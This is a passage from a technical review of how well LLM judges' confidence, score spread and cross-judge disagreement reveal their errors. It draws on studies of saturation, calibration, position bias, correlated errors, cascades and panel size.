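The evaluator sees only the probability of the verdict given the one piece of reasoning that the judge happened to write. Suppose a judge would argue for response A in 60 of 100 runs and for B in the other 40, and its verdict matches its argument 99.9% of the time. Its overall probability of choosing A is then 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 0.6. But the token probability of its verdict is 0.999 on nearly every run, whichever response it chooses. This is called saturation: the uncertainty is in which argument the judge writes, so the verdict token's probability no longer shows it.

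*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) measured saturation while developing a way to estimate confidence from a judge's written reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini checked news summaries, claims about Wikipedia articles and biomedical claims against their sources, and returned its analysis and verdict in a structured format. Between 99.4% and 100% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. The AUROC was 0.37 on the summaries, 0.52 on the Wikipedia claims and 0.51 on the biomedical claims. For three Qwen3.5 models, tested on the first two tasks, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.49.

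A signal that hardly varies can still have an AUROC well below 0.5, because AUROC depends only on rank order and 0.99995 ranks above 0.99991. On the news summaries, all four models tended to have slightly higher token probabilities when they were wrong. A team could reverse that ranking, but reversing it for GPT-4.1-mini on the Wikipedia claims would make the ranking there slightly worse than chance. Nearly every verdict would also pass any threshold a team is likely to choose, such as 0.9 or 0.99.

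But saturation is not universal. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, also tested GPT-4.1-mini on the company's criteria for AI-written text about job seekers. Token probability had an AUROC of at least 0.60 on all seven criteria they compared, and it beat stated confidence on three of the four where they measured both. Some of the highest values are based on very few errors. The AUROC of 0.91 on whether a text makes any claims about the candidate, for example, comes from about six errors in 476 samples. The judge made nearly 60 errors when checking whether such claims were accurate, and there token probability had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.63 for stated confidence.

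Written reasoning isn't the only cause of extreme values. The prompts that Tian and colleagues print put the verdict before the explanation, yet GPT-4.1's token probabilities were far too high. Its verdicts were right 63% of the time and its ECE was 0.34, which implies an average probability of about 98% if it was overconfident throughout.

Landesberg compared the two signals on 490 pairs of responses. In one condition the judge gave an explicit probability that response A was better, and in the other Landesberg took that probability from the tokens.

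| Range of the probability that A is better | Average stated probability | A actually won | Average token probability | A actually won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. The stated probabilities were most useful at the extremes. In the middle of the range, A won less often when the stated probability was 0.69 than when it was 0.43.

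Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, and Google removed them from Gemini starting with version 3.0. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.4 only when reasoning is turned off. A team that wants one of these models to reason before judging may therefore have to ask it for its confidence.

### Fourteen judges on hard comparisons

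Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of 350 pairs of responses to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. They measured stated confidence, the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority, and token probability where available. The table shows eight of the models and their accuracy when stating their confidence.

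| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

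Mistral-Nemo was the most overconfident, followed by GPT-4.1-nano. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability for six of the eight models with both figures (all but DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Nemo).

These differences in ECE mostly reflect differences in accuracy. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. When the models state their confidence, this sum is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. Weak judges were about as confident as strong ones, so a team choosing a judge can't take high average confidence as evidence of a good one.

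The scoring may have made the judges look more overconfident than they were. Four models were right on at most 42% of the pairs, which is worse than a coin flip. *JudgeBench*'s standard procedure shows a judge each pair in both orders and marks it wrong if it contradicts itself, so a judge that guesses is right only about a quarter of the time. If Tian and colleagues followed this procedure, they compared confidence in a single verdict with accuracy over two verdicts.

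The study's breakdown by confidence gives some idea of how well each judge's confidence ranks its verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave 38% of its verdicts a confidence above 90 or (presumably rarely) below 10, and 83% of those were right, compared with about 51% of the rest. So although GPT-4.1 was overconfident, a reviewer who read only the rest would find errors in about half of them, compared with 37% in a random selection. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20% of its most confident verdicts and about 26% of the others, so its confidence would not help a reviewer find errors.

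Tian and colleagues propose a measure for these outer bands of confidence, the TH-Score:

TH = (exp(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in the bands.

This formula gives 15.1 for GPT-4.1, exactly twice the published score of 7.55. The other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, so the order of the models is unchanged. A more serious problem is that the TH-Score can be high even when confidence doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. A judge that gives 95% confidence on every verdict and is right on 80% of them would score 35 under the formula, more than twice GPT-4.1's score.

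Their remedy is "LLM-as-a-Fuser", in which one model reads the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several judges and then decides. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the fuser, accuracy was 86% and ECE was 0.06, compared with 80% and 0.11 for a majority vote. Qwen overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. GPT-4o overruled it correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, and was no more accurate as a fuser than when judging alone. A team would need labelled items to find out whether its fuser overrules the majority correctly more often than wrongly, and it would have to pay for the whole panel of judges on every item.

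### An experiment with loaded dice

Lail ruled out faulty labels by using 500 simulated three-sided dice with exactly known biases. Each die came with a description at one of four levels of detail, assigned at random regardless of its bias. GPT-5.6 Terra read the description, predicted how 100 rolls would divide among the faces and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Lail measured error on the same 0-to-2 scale as for the annotators' labels. If a three-sided die lands on its faces 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a prediction of one-third for each face has an error of 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.23 = 0.53.

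| Description of the die | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak: little more than that the die is loaded | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional: which way it leans | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong: nearly complete information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The paper gives the error for the directional descriptions as 0.34 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix, but the pattern is the same with either figure. The discrepancy for the strong descriptions is bigger. Lail writes that confidence was calibrated only when information was nearly complete, but for these descriptions both tables show almost no error and a confidence of just 14.8, which is severe underconfidence.

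The item-level result suggests the tables are right. Across the 500 dice, the judge's stated confidence had a rank correlation of +0.22 with its error, so it tended to be more confident when its error was larger. If it had been highly confident on the strongly described dice, which had by far the smallest errors, the correlation would have been negative.

Lail then simulated reviewing the 10% of dice with the lowest confidence. This did 1.8 percentage points better than choosing dice at random, but the 95% interval, from −14 to +18, is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate loss. A selection this small would come mostly from the weakly described dice, where confidence was near zero and errors were large. It would miss the dice without a description, where errors were just as large but confidence was over 90.

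If the judge took "confidence" to mean whether its forecast was reasonable given what it had been told, that would explain its confidence on the dice with no description but not on the weakly described ones. With no description, a third for each face is the best forecast anyone could make, so 90.9 is a sensible answer. A third for each face is also the best forecast if you know only that a die is loaded, and not which way, so confidence should have stayed high for the weakly described dice, but it fell to 0.4.

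The judge may instead have assumed by default that a die was fair. That would explain why its confidence was high without a description and collapsed when the die was described as loaded. If so, the judge did rate its chance of being right, but based that rating on a false assumption.

Neither reading explains the judge's confidence on the strongly described dice, where the forecast was both reasonable and almost perfect. The judge may have been rating its chance of predicting the 100 rolls exactly, which is low even for someone who knows the die. That wouldn't explain its confidence on dice without a description, where the chance is also low. No single reading fits all four levels, so the judge may have interpreted the question differently depending on the description.

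The experiment used one model and one prompt design, and forecasting dice is an unusual task for a judge. The same model's stated confidence also averaged about 90 when it predicted how human annotators would label pairs of sentences. The correlation between confidence and error on that task was −0.13, so higher confidence went with only slightly lower error.

### Short-answer grading

Stated confidence does better when models grade students' answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on long answers in chemistry and short answers in general science and electronics. For each answer, the model saw the question, the student's answer and one criterion, and judged whether the answer met it.

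*Do LLM Judges Know Where They Are Wrong?* compares three measures of a judge's confidence: a stated confidence from 1 to 10, the token probability of "yes" or "no", and the agreement among five sampled verdicts. Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error on all three datasets, for both small and large models, averaging 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. It also took a fifth of the compute that agreement did.

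The lead disappears when the measures are used to choose which verdicts to review. Averaged over all models and datasets, the AUROC was 0.61 for stated confidence, 0.61 for token probability and 0.56 for agreement. Among the small models, stated confidence ranked verdicts slightly better than token probability on every dataset. Among the large models, token probability did better on two of the three datasets. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.728, came from the token probabilities of Qwen3-80B-Instruct on general science.

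Much of the advantage in ECE comes from average confidence. All five samples agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, so agreement averaged 97%. Accuracy was around 74%, and that gap alone produces an ECE of about 0.23. Recalibration could close most of the gap without changing how the verdicts rank by confidence.

The same skew affects thresholds. Of the stated and token confidence values combined, 86% were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues therefore advise basing the threshold on the values a model actually produces. Even then, a team that tolerated errors in only 5% of accepted grades could accept no more than about a fifth of all grades without review.

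In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 4,562 answers from the same general science dataset. They recalibrated each signal with Platt scaling, using 10% of the answers, and tested on the rest.

| Signal | Seven models, no recalibration: ECE | Seven models: AUROC | GPT-OSS-20B, recalibrated: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
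| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.61 | 0.051 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.61 | 0.096 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.229 | 0.56 | 0.029 |

Agreement now had the lowest ECE, followed by stated confidence. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Cong and colleagues converted every signal into a probability that the *student* was right, whereas Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues estimated the probability that the *grader* was right. But the reversal fits the idea that stated confidence did best in the larger study partly because it was less extreme on average.

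In the second study, all three signals were better than chance on AUROC, but token probability again did worst. Cong and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the model has already committed to a decision by the time it produces the label. Another possible reason is that their formula takes the probability of the label directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between, while the grade came from a separate run of a model that normally reasons. The token probability may therefore have measured the model's judgment before reasoning rather than its confidence in the final grade.

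### Where stated confidence works and where it fails

The studies differ in task, model and prompt at once, so comparing them can't isolate what makes stated confidence useful, though it does show roughly how well stated confidence ranks verdicts.

| Task | Judge | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading students' answers (Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues) | Three small models | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
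| The same | Four large models | 0.61 to 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Does the text make claims about a candidate? (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Does it promise too much? | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Are its claims accurate? | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Does it pick relevant skills? | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Stated confidence separates correct judgments from wrong ones better than chance in every row. In each of these tasks, the judge has the text, the criterion and usually the source, so it can base its doubt on visible signs of difficulty, such as a vague student answer or a claim that only partly matches a résumé.

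The worst failures come when the prompt gives no sign that anything is missing. The dice without a description are the clearest example, because Lail changed only the information and the judge was most confident when it had none. The impossible delivery promise in Reply 2 of the support example is similar. Li and colleagues also found that when language models compared pieces of prose without a reference answer, every model they tested was close to chance and still confident. Having the information is not enough, though, because the judge had low confidence on the strongly described dice.

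Stronger models do somewhat better. In the grading study, average AUROC for stated confidence rose from 0.58 for the small models to 0.63 for the large ones. Hsiao found that when GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rated summaries on criteria where experts disagree, their stated scores matched human ratings better than token-based scores did, while the reverse was true of earlier GPT models. However, a judge can match human ratings more closely without getting better at identifying its own mistakes. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 on pairs of responses, between 25% and 41% of its errors still had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 12% to 21% for the cheaper JEV.

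The wording of the question may matter too. The graders rated their confidence in a yes-or-no verdict, which is either right or wrong. The judge in the dice experiment rated a forecast of three shares, which can be reasonable but far from the truth, or close but not exact. Asking for the probability that a human expert would give the same verdict removes some of this ambiguity, but it can't supply information whose absence the judge doesn't detect.

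## What score spread and disagreement between judges can and cannot reveal

A team can estimate a judge's uncertainty without asking how confident it is, by running the judge several times on the same item or by running several judges. If the scores differ, some of them must be wrong. But identical scores can all be wrong in the same way, so spread reveals error only to the extent that the error varies between runs or judges.

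### Bias and noise in one judge's scores

Let *R* be the reference label for an item and *X*ₖ the judge's score on run *k*. Then

*X*ₖ = *R* + *b* + *ε*ₖ,

where *b* is the judge's stable bias on this item, meaning the amount by which its average over many runs would miss the label. The sampling noise *ε* averages zero and has variance σ². Bias can differ from item to item, so a judge may score one item 3 points too high and another 3 points too low without being generous or harsh overall.

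If the team averages *K* runs, the expected squared error is

E[(mean score − *R*)²] = *b*² + σ²/*K*.

The variance of the *K* scores estimates σ². It gives no direct information about *b*, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the differences between them.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores from one judge | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 6, 7, 6, 6 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 |
| Variance of the scores | 0 | 0.5 |
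| Human score | 4 | 6 |
| Error of the mean | +3 | 0 |

A team that reviews the item with more spread would check item 2, whose mean score is exactly right, and miss the 3-point error on item 1.

Spread can still help if noise makes up most of the error, or if noise and bias tend to be large on the same items, perhaps because difficult items cause both. But measuring spread takes several runs, and averaging those runs removes part of the error that spread would have helped identify. Suppose every item has a bias of 1 point up or down. Half the items are noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 across runs, and half are steady, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

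| Runs averaged | Expected squared error, noisy items | Expected squared error, steady items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

With a single run, the noisy items have four times the squared error of the steady ones, so reviewing them first makes sense. After 20 runs, the two groups have almost the same error, and nearly all of it is bias.

Whether a judge's error counts as noise or bias depends on what the team varies between runs. A preference for whichever response comes first is part of the bias if the team repeats the same prompt, but it shows up as spread if the team swaps the order on half the runs. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that agreement across repeated samples from one prompt measures only the randomness in generating the answer. To find out whether the verdict depends on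 the wording of the instructions, a team has to vary the wording.

### Consistent judges with strong biases

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They measured consistency by running a judge three to five times on each item, with caching turned off so that every run produced a new answer. They measured position bias by showing each pair of responses in both orders and counting how often the response in the first position won. Position bias is the distance between that proportion and 0.5, the value expected from a judge with no preference for either position.

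Sixteen judges took both tests. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10.

| Judge, on MT-Bench | Test-retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 16 judges, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21. Ignoring ties, this bias corresponds to choosing the same position about 69% of the time. On *JudgeBench*, its agreement with the answer key was only 0.289 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

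All the runs used temperature 0, at which a model almost always picks its most likely next word, so some of the consistency comes from the setup. Norman and colleagues also turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both consistent and nearly free of position bias, so high consistency isn't evidence of a problem, though it doesn't rule one out.

Swapping the order reveals this bias. When the order changed, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. But a team can expose only the biases it thinks to test for. Reordering would not reveal that the delivery promise in Reply 2 of the support example is impossible to keep.

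A judge can also be stable because it overlooks differences that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges rate whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They then edited the claims, changing only the style or format in some cases and the substance in others. For example, a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin became a claim that it does so in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With cut-offs chosen so that the judges were at least 90% stable under the style edits, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

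In Zhu's own experiment, the judge's errors leaned heavily in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A stable bias would produce this kind of pattern, but Zhu ran the judge only once per answer, so the experiment can't show whether the same errors would recur.

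The same experiment shows why consistency across a checklist is a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing, measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality.

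### Extra runs for the noisiest items

If some items are noisier than others, running the judge equally often on all of them wastes money. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose sending each new run to the item with the largest σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ, where *n*ᵢ is the number of runs it has already had. With a total budget of *B* runs, this ends close to

*n*ᵢ = *B* × σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

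A team doesn't know the variances in advance, so a practical version called ROBIN-HOOD first scores every item the same number of times to estimate them. It then allocates the remaining runs using the upper end of each estimate, so that an item doesn't get too few runs because its early scores happened to be similar.

Saha and colleagues collected 30 ratings from each of two small models on 1,000 chatbot answers, and simulated each new run by drawing one of the 30 at random. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the largest error under equal allocation was 0.41 points after 50,000 draws and 0.29 after 100,000. ROBIN-HOOD reached 0.27 after 50,000, so it needed about half as many draws to reach a similar error.

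"Error" here means distance from the judge's own average. The method assumes that noise averages out around the true score, which means *b* is zero on every item. If it isn't, the average settles at *R* + *b*. Of the two items above, the method would use almost all its extra runs on item 2, which is already right, and leave item 1 at 7. The method does save runs for a team that wants the judge's average score. Correlation with human ratings also rose as Saha and colleagues used more runs, as it should when noise falls, but extra runs can't improve it once the noise is gone.

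Sometimes a judge's repeated samples contain little noise for a majority vote to remove. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested majority votes over repeated samples from the same judge. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one sample, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between the errors of two samples on the same item was 0.944 to 0.972. When an error is simply 0 or 1, this correlation equals the share of the error variance that lies between items, so it shows how much of the error is stable. It also determines how often two samples disagree. If a judge is wrong on a share *q* of its verdicts and the error correlation is *ρ*, two samples disagree on

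2(1 − *ρ*) × *q*(1 − *q*)

of the items. For Qwen3-1.7B, that is between 1% and 3% of items, although the judge is wrong on more than half. Spread could flag only a small fraction of its errors. The correlations for MiniMax's judges were lower, at 0.664 to 0.706, which leaves about a third of the error variance where repeated sampling can detect it.

### Errors that spread does find

Score spread is good for detecting errors that come from noise. If a judge chooses the right response on 6 runs out of 10, any single verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong, and repeated runs will usually disagree. A team that keeps only one verdict per item in production can use this disagreement to find its riskiest verdicts.

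Wagner, Desmond and colleagues' early study, *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), found that a related signal could work on real judging tasks. To provoke disagreement, they told the judge to argue for each available rating in turn, then measured how likely it was to choose each rating after reading each argument. With five ratings, this takes five arguments and 25 further prompts per item. They counted a verdict as low-uncertainty if only that rating had a high average probability across all the arguments.

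Low-uncertainty verdicts were more accurate in all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets, but the size of the difference varied enormously.

| Dataset | Judge | Accuracy, low uncertainty | Accuracy, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3-70B | 91% | 50% |
| Reliance Study | Llama-3-70B | 85% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3-8B | 68% | 59% |
| FeedbackQA | Llama-3-70B | 71% | 67% |
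| News summaries | Llama-3-70B | 26% | 24% |

In the best case, the judge was 78% accurate overall, which implies that about two-thirds of its verdicts were labeled low-uncertainty. Reviewing the other third would have caught about 70% of the errors. On news summaries, the same model's uncertainty labels were almost useless for finding errors.

Wagner and colleagues picked the best threshold separately for each dataset and model, which tends to make results look better than they are. Still, threshold tuning alone can't easily explain a difference in the same direction in every combination. On another dataset, Feedback Collection, the low-uncertainty verdicts were 100% accurate, but they made up fewer than 10% of all verdicts.

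Having a judge argue for every possible rating may reveal uncertainty that ordinary resampling misses. A judge that writes much the same argument on every run will keep giving the same verdict, even if a good argument for another rating would change it. Agreement among resampled verdicts was the weakest signal in the short-answer grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, but the two studies' tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither study ran both methods on the same verdicts.

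### The arithmetic of two judges

A second judge can expose a bias that belongs only to the first. It can't expose a bias that both judges have. Suppose their errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ average zero, have the same variance *v* and have a correlation of *r*. The reference label cancels when you subtract one score from the other, so the variance of their disagreement is

var(*e*₁ − *e*₂) = 2*v*(1 − *r*).

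The variance of the error in their average is

var((*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2) = *v*(1 + *r*)/2.

As *r* rises, disagreement shrinks while the error of the average grows.

| Error correlation *r* | Variance of the disagreement | Variance of the average's error | Share of one judge's error variance that the disagreement explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2*v* | 0.5*v* | 50% |
| 0.5 | *v* | 0.75*v* | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.4*v* | 0.9*v* | 10% |
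| 0.95 | 0.1*v* | 0.975*v* | 2.5% |

At *r* = 0.8, the variance of the disagreement is a fifth of what it would be for independent judges, so the judges appear to confirm each other. But averaging their scores removes only a tenth of a single judge's error variance. The last column, (1 − *r*)/2, is the squared correlation between the disagreement and one judge's error.

If the team uses the average as its verdict, disagreement can be even less useful. Its covariance with the error of the average is

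cov(*e*₁ − *e*₂, (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2) = (*v* − *v*)/2 = 0.

If the errors are also jointly normal and *v* is the same for every item, the size of the disagreement doesn't indicate how large the average's error is. Disagreement becomes informative when *v* varies, because a difficult item raises both the disagreement and the average's error. So a team that reviews the items on which its judges disagree assumes that difficult items will lead the judges to different wrong answers. It will miss any difficult item that leads them to the same wrong answer.

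### Different kinds of judge, the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges that work differently also make different errors. They mainly compared Jev (spelled JEV above) with three LLM judges that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Jev is the cheap judge that passed its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 in an earlier example, an arrangement Rao and Callison-Burch call a cascade. They call a judge like Jev, which returns only probabilities, a decision model.

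Every judge rated the same 5,003 pairs of one text and one criterion. The pairs came from nine datasets with human labels, called panels here. Two panels, on chemistry answers and health advice, had yes-or-no criteria. The other seven mostly used ordered levels and covered material such as dialogues, chatbot replies and the language learners' essays in ELLIPSE.

Jev's confidence was a usable but fairly weak predictor of its errors. Its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the seven panels with ordered levels, and 0.49 on ELLIPSE, which is no better than chance.

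The LLM judges would have been little help in catching the errors Jev made with high confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels, 84 in all, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same pairs. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%. That baseline is how often each LLM judge gave the same answer on other pairs with the same criterion and human label, so it allows for a general tendency to score too low.

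The share barely changed with stronger judges. It was 97.2% when the LLM judges used high reasoning effort and 94.8% when Rao and Callison-Burch switched to more expensive models from the same three companies. They also tested a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, and the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

The LLM judges repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. In its top confidence band, they repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of its errors, depending on the panel. A team would normally accept verdicts this confident without review, and if it did ask a second judge, that judge would usually agree with the wrong ones.

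Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear criterion. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on pairs where the raters had disagreed. The judges may have agreed on a defensible rating that the averaged human label doesn't reflect. A team that wants its judge to follow the human standard would still need to find these items, but it wouldn't find them by looking for disagreement between judges.

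On every panel with ordered levels, the judges also agreed more with each other than with the human labels. The table reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and near misses receive partial credit. The last column compares a cascade starting with Jev with the best single judge.

| Panel | Agreement between judges | Agreement with human labels | Cascade's accuracy minus the best single judge's, in points |
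|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.1 |
| FED-Turn (dialogue turns) | 0.57 | 0.39 | −7.3 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 0.61 | 0.35 | −0.9 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | −0.9 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.70 | 0.46 | +0.6 |
| USR-TC (dialogue replies) | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.7 |
| USR-PC (dialogue replies) | 0.61 | 0.50 | +0.8 |

On ELLIPSE, Jev and the three LLM judges shared a bias against high scores. Human raters put 36.3% of the pairs at the top two levels, while none of the four put more than 4.2% there. The Decider came closer to the human scores, and Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why. The Decider's training data included HelpSteer2's human ratings, so at least some of its advantage on that panel may come from that training.

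The shared errors also limit how accurate a cascade can be. It can be more accurate than the LLM judge alone only if Jev is right on some of the accepted pairs that the LLM judge would have got wrong. The best cascade for each panel with ordered levels had at most 14 such pairs.

No cascade from Jev to one of the three LLM judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold using the test data. When they chose the threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half, the largest gain in the main runs was 1.5 points, on the health advice. The cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

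Cascades were much better at saving money than at raising accuracy. On seven of the nine panels, a cascade matched the accuracy of the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. The earlier cascade with GPT-6 also cut costs sharply but barely raised accuracy.

### How many independent votes a panel of judges is worth

Adding more judges has the same limitation. For *k* judges with equal error variance *v* and an average error correlation of *r*, the error of their average has variance

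*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

That is the same as the average of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.8 even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) calculated the effective size of a panel of 32 models in three ways. It used 1,000 items from each of three tasks in ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item.

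| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes, counting each verdict as right or wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Number of people whose labels would match the full human distribution equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Number of people whose labels would be equally varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

On the simplest measure, 32 judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. The formula above then gives an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, so adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the total much above two. On the second measure, Li, Yu and Li estimate that their 32 judges already achieve 94% to 96% of what an unlimited panel would. In a separate test of whether online comments were toxic, a different set of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.68 independent votes.

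The third measure is 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the second. A panel can therefore show as much variety as six people while matching human opinion only as well as three or four. This happens when the judges' errors differ enough to produce that variety but don't cancel out well enough to make the panel as accurate as six people.

A small example from Li, Yu and Li shows that a more diverse panel of judges can have a higher error. The first panel has four judges that form two identical pairs, with no correlation between the pairs, so the average correlation across the six possible pairings is 1/3. The second panel has four judges whose errors all correlate at 0.5. It is 14% more diverse on Li, Yu and Li's measure because it contains no duplicates, but its squared error is 25% higher because its average correlation is higher.

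Choosing a panel's judges carefully can help a little. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The majority vote became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and the diversity measure rose by 25% to 56%. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, so they helped because they differed from the other judges. However, the panels were chosen and tested on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

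Adding a second model may still help more than running the same one again. Yang and colleagues' repeated Qwen3 samples typically had an error correlation of 0.95, which limits them to the equivalent of about 1.05 independent votes, compared with about two for Li, Yu and Li's mixed panel. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different. Yang and colleagues also found that juries of different models were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

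### Choosing between agents of similar quality

Teams often use a judge to decide which of two versions of a product to release. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this with 25 configurations of customer-service agents, built on models from six providers. The agents talked to simulated customers, and a judge scored the conversations. A mostly automatic check then determined whether the agent had completed the task, for example by making the right change in the shop's database.

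The average scores from Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as the check did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27 (31%) of the 87 pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, compared with 0.9% of the 211 pairs with larger differences.

Bodhwani and colleagues tried 21 cheap signals on the close pairs, including other judges, satisfaction scores, whether the conversation had finished, and averages weighted by confidence. They report that none beat the best single judge. The average of four judges also got exactly 27 of the 87 pairs wrong. (Their breakdown gives GPT-5.4 alone 26 errors, but a difference of one pair hardly matters.)

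They blame shared errors, since the judges' scores had pairwise correlations of 0.67 to 0.98 and the judges tended to reverse the same pairs. But when they compared five signals, at least one was wrong on 60 of the close pairs. All five were wrong on only 4 of those pairs, and just one was wrong on 22. This doesn't contradict the high correlations, because the five signals included a satisfaction score as well as judges, but it suggests that shared judge error is only part of the explanation.

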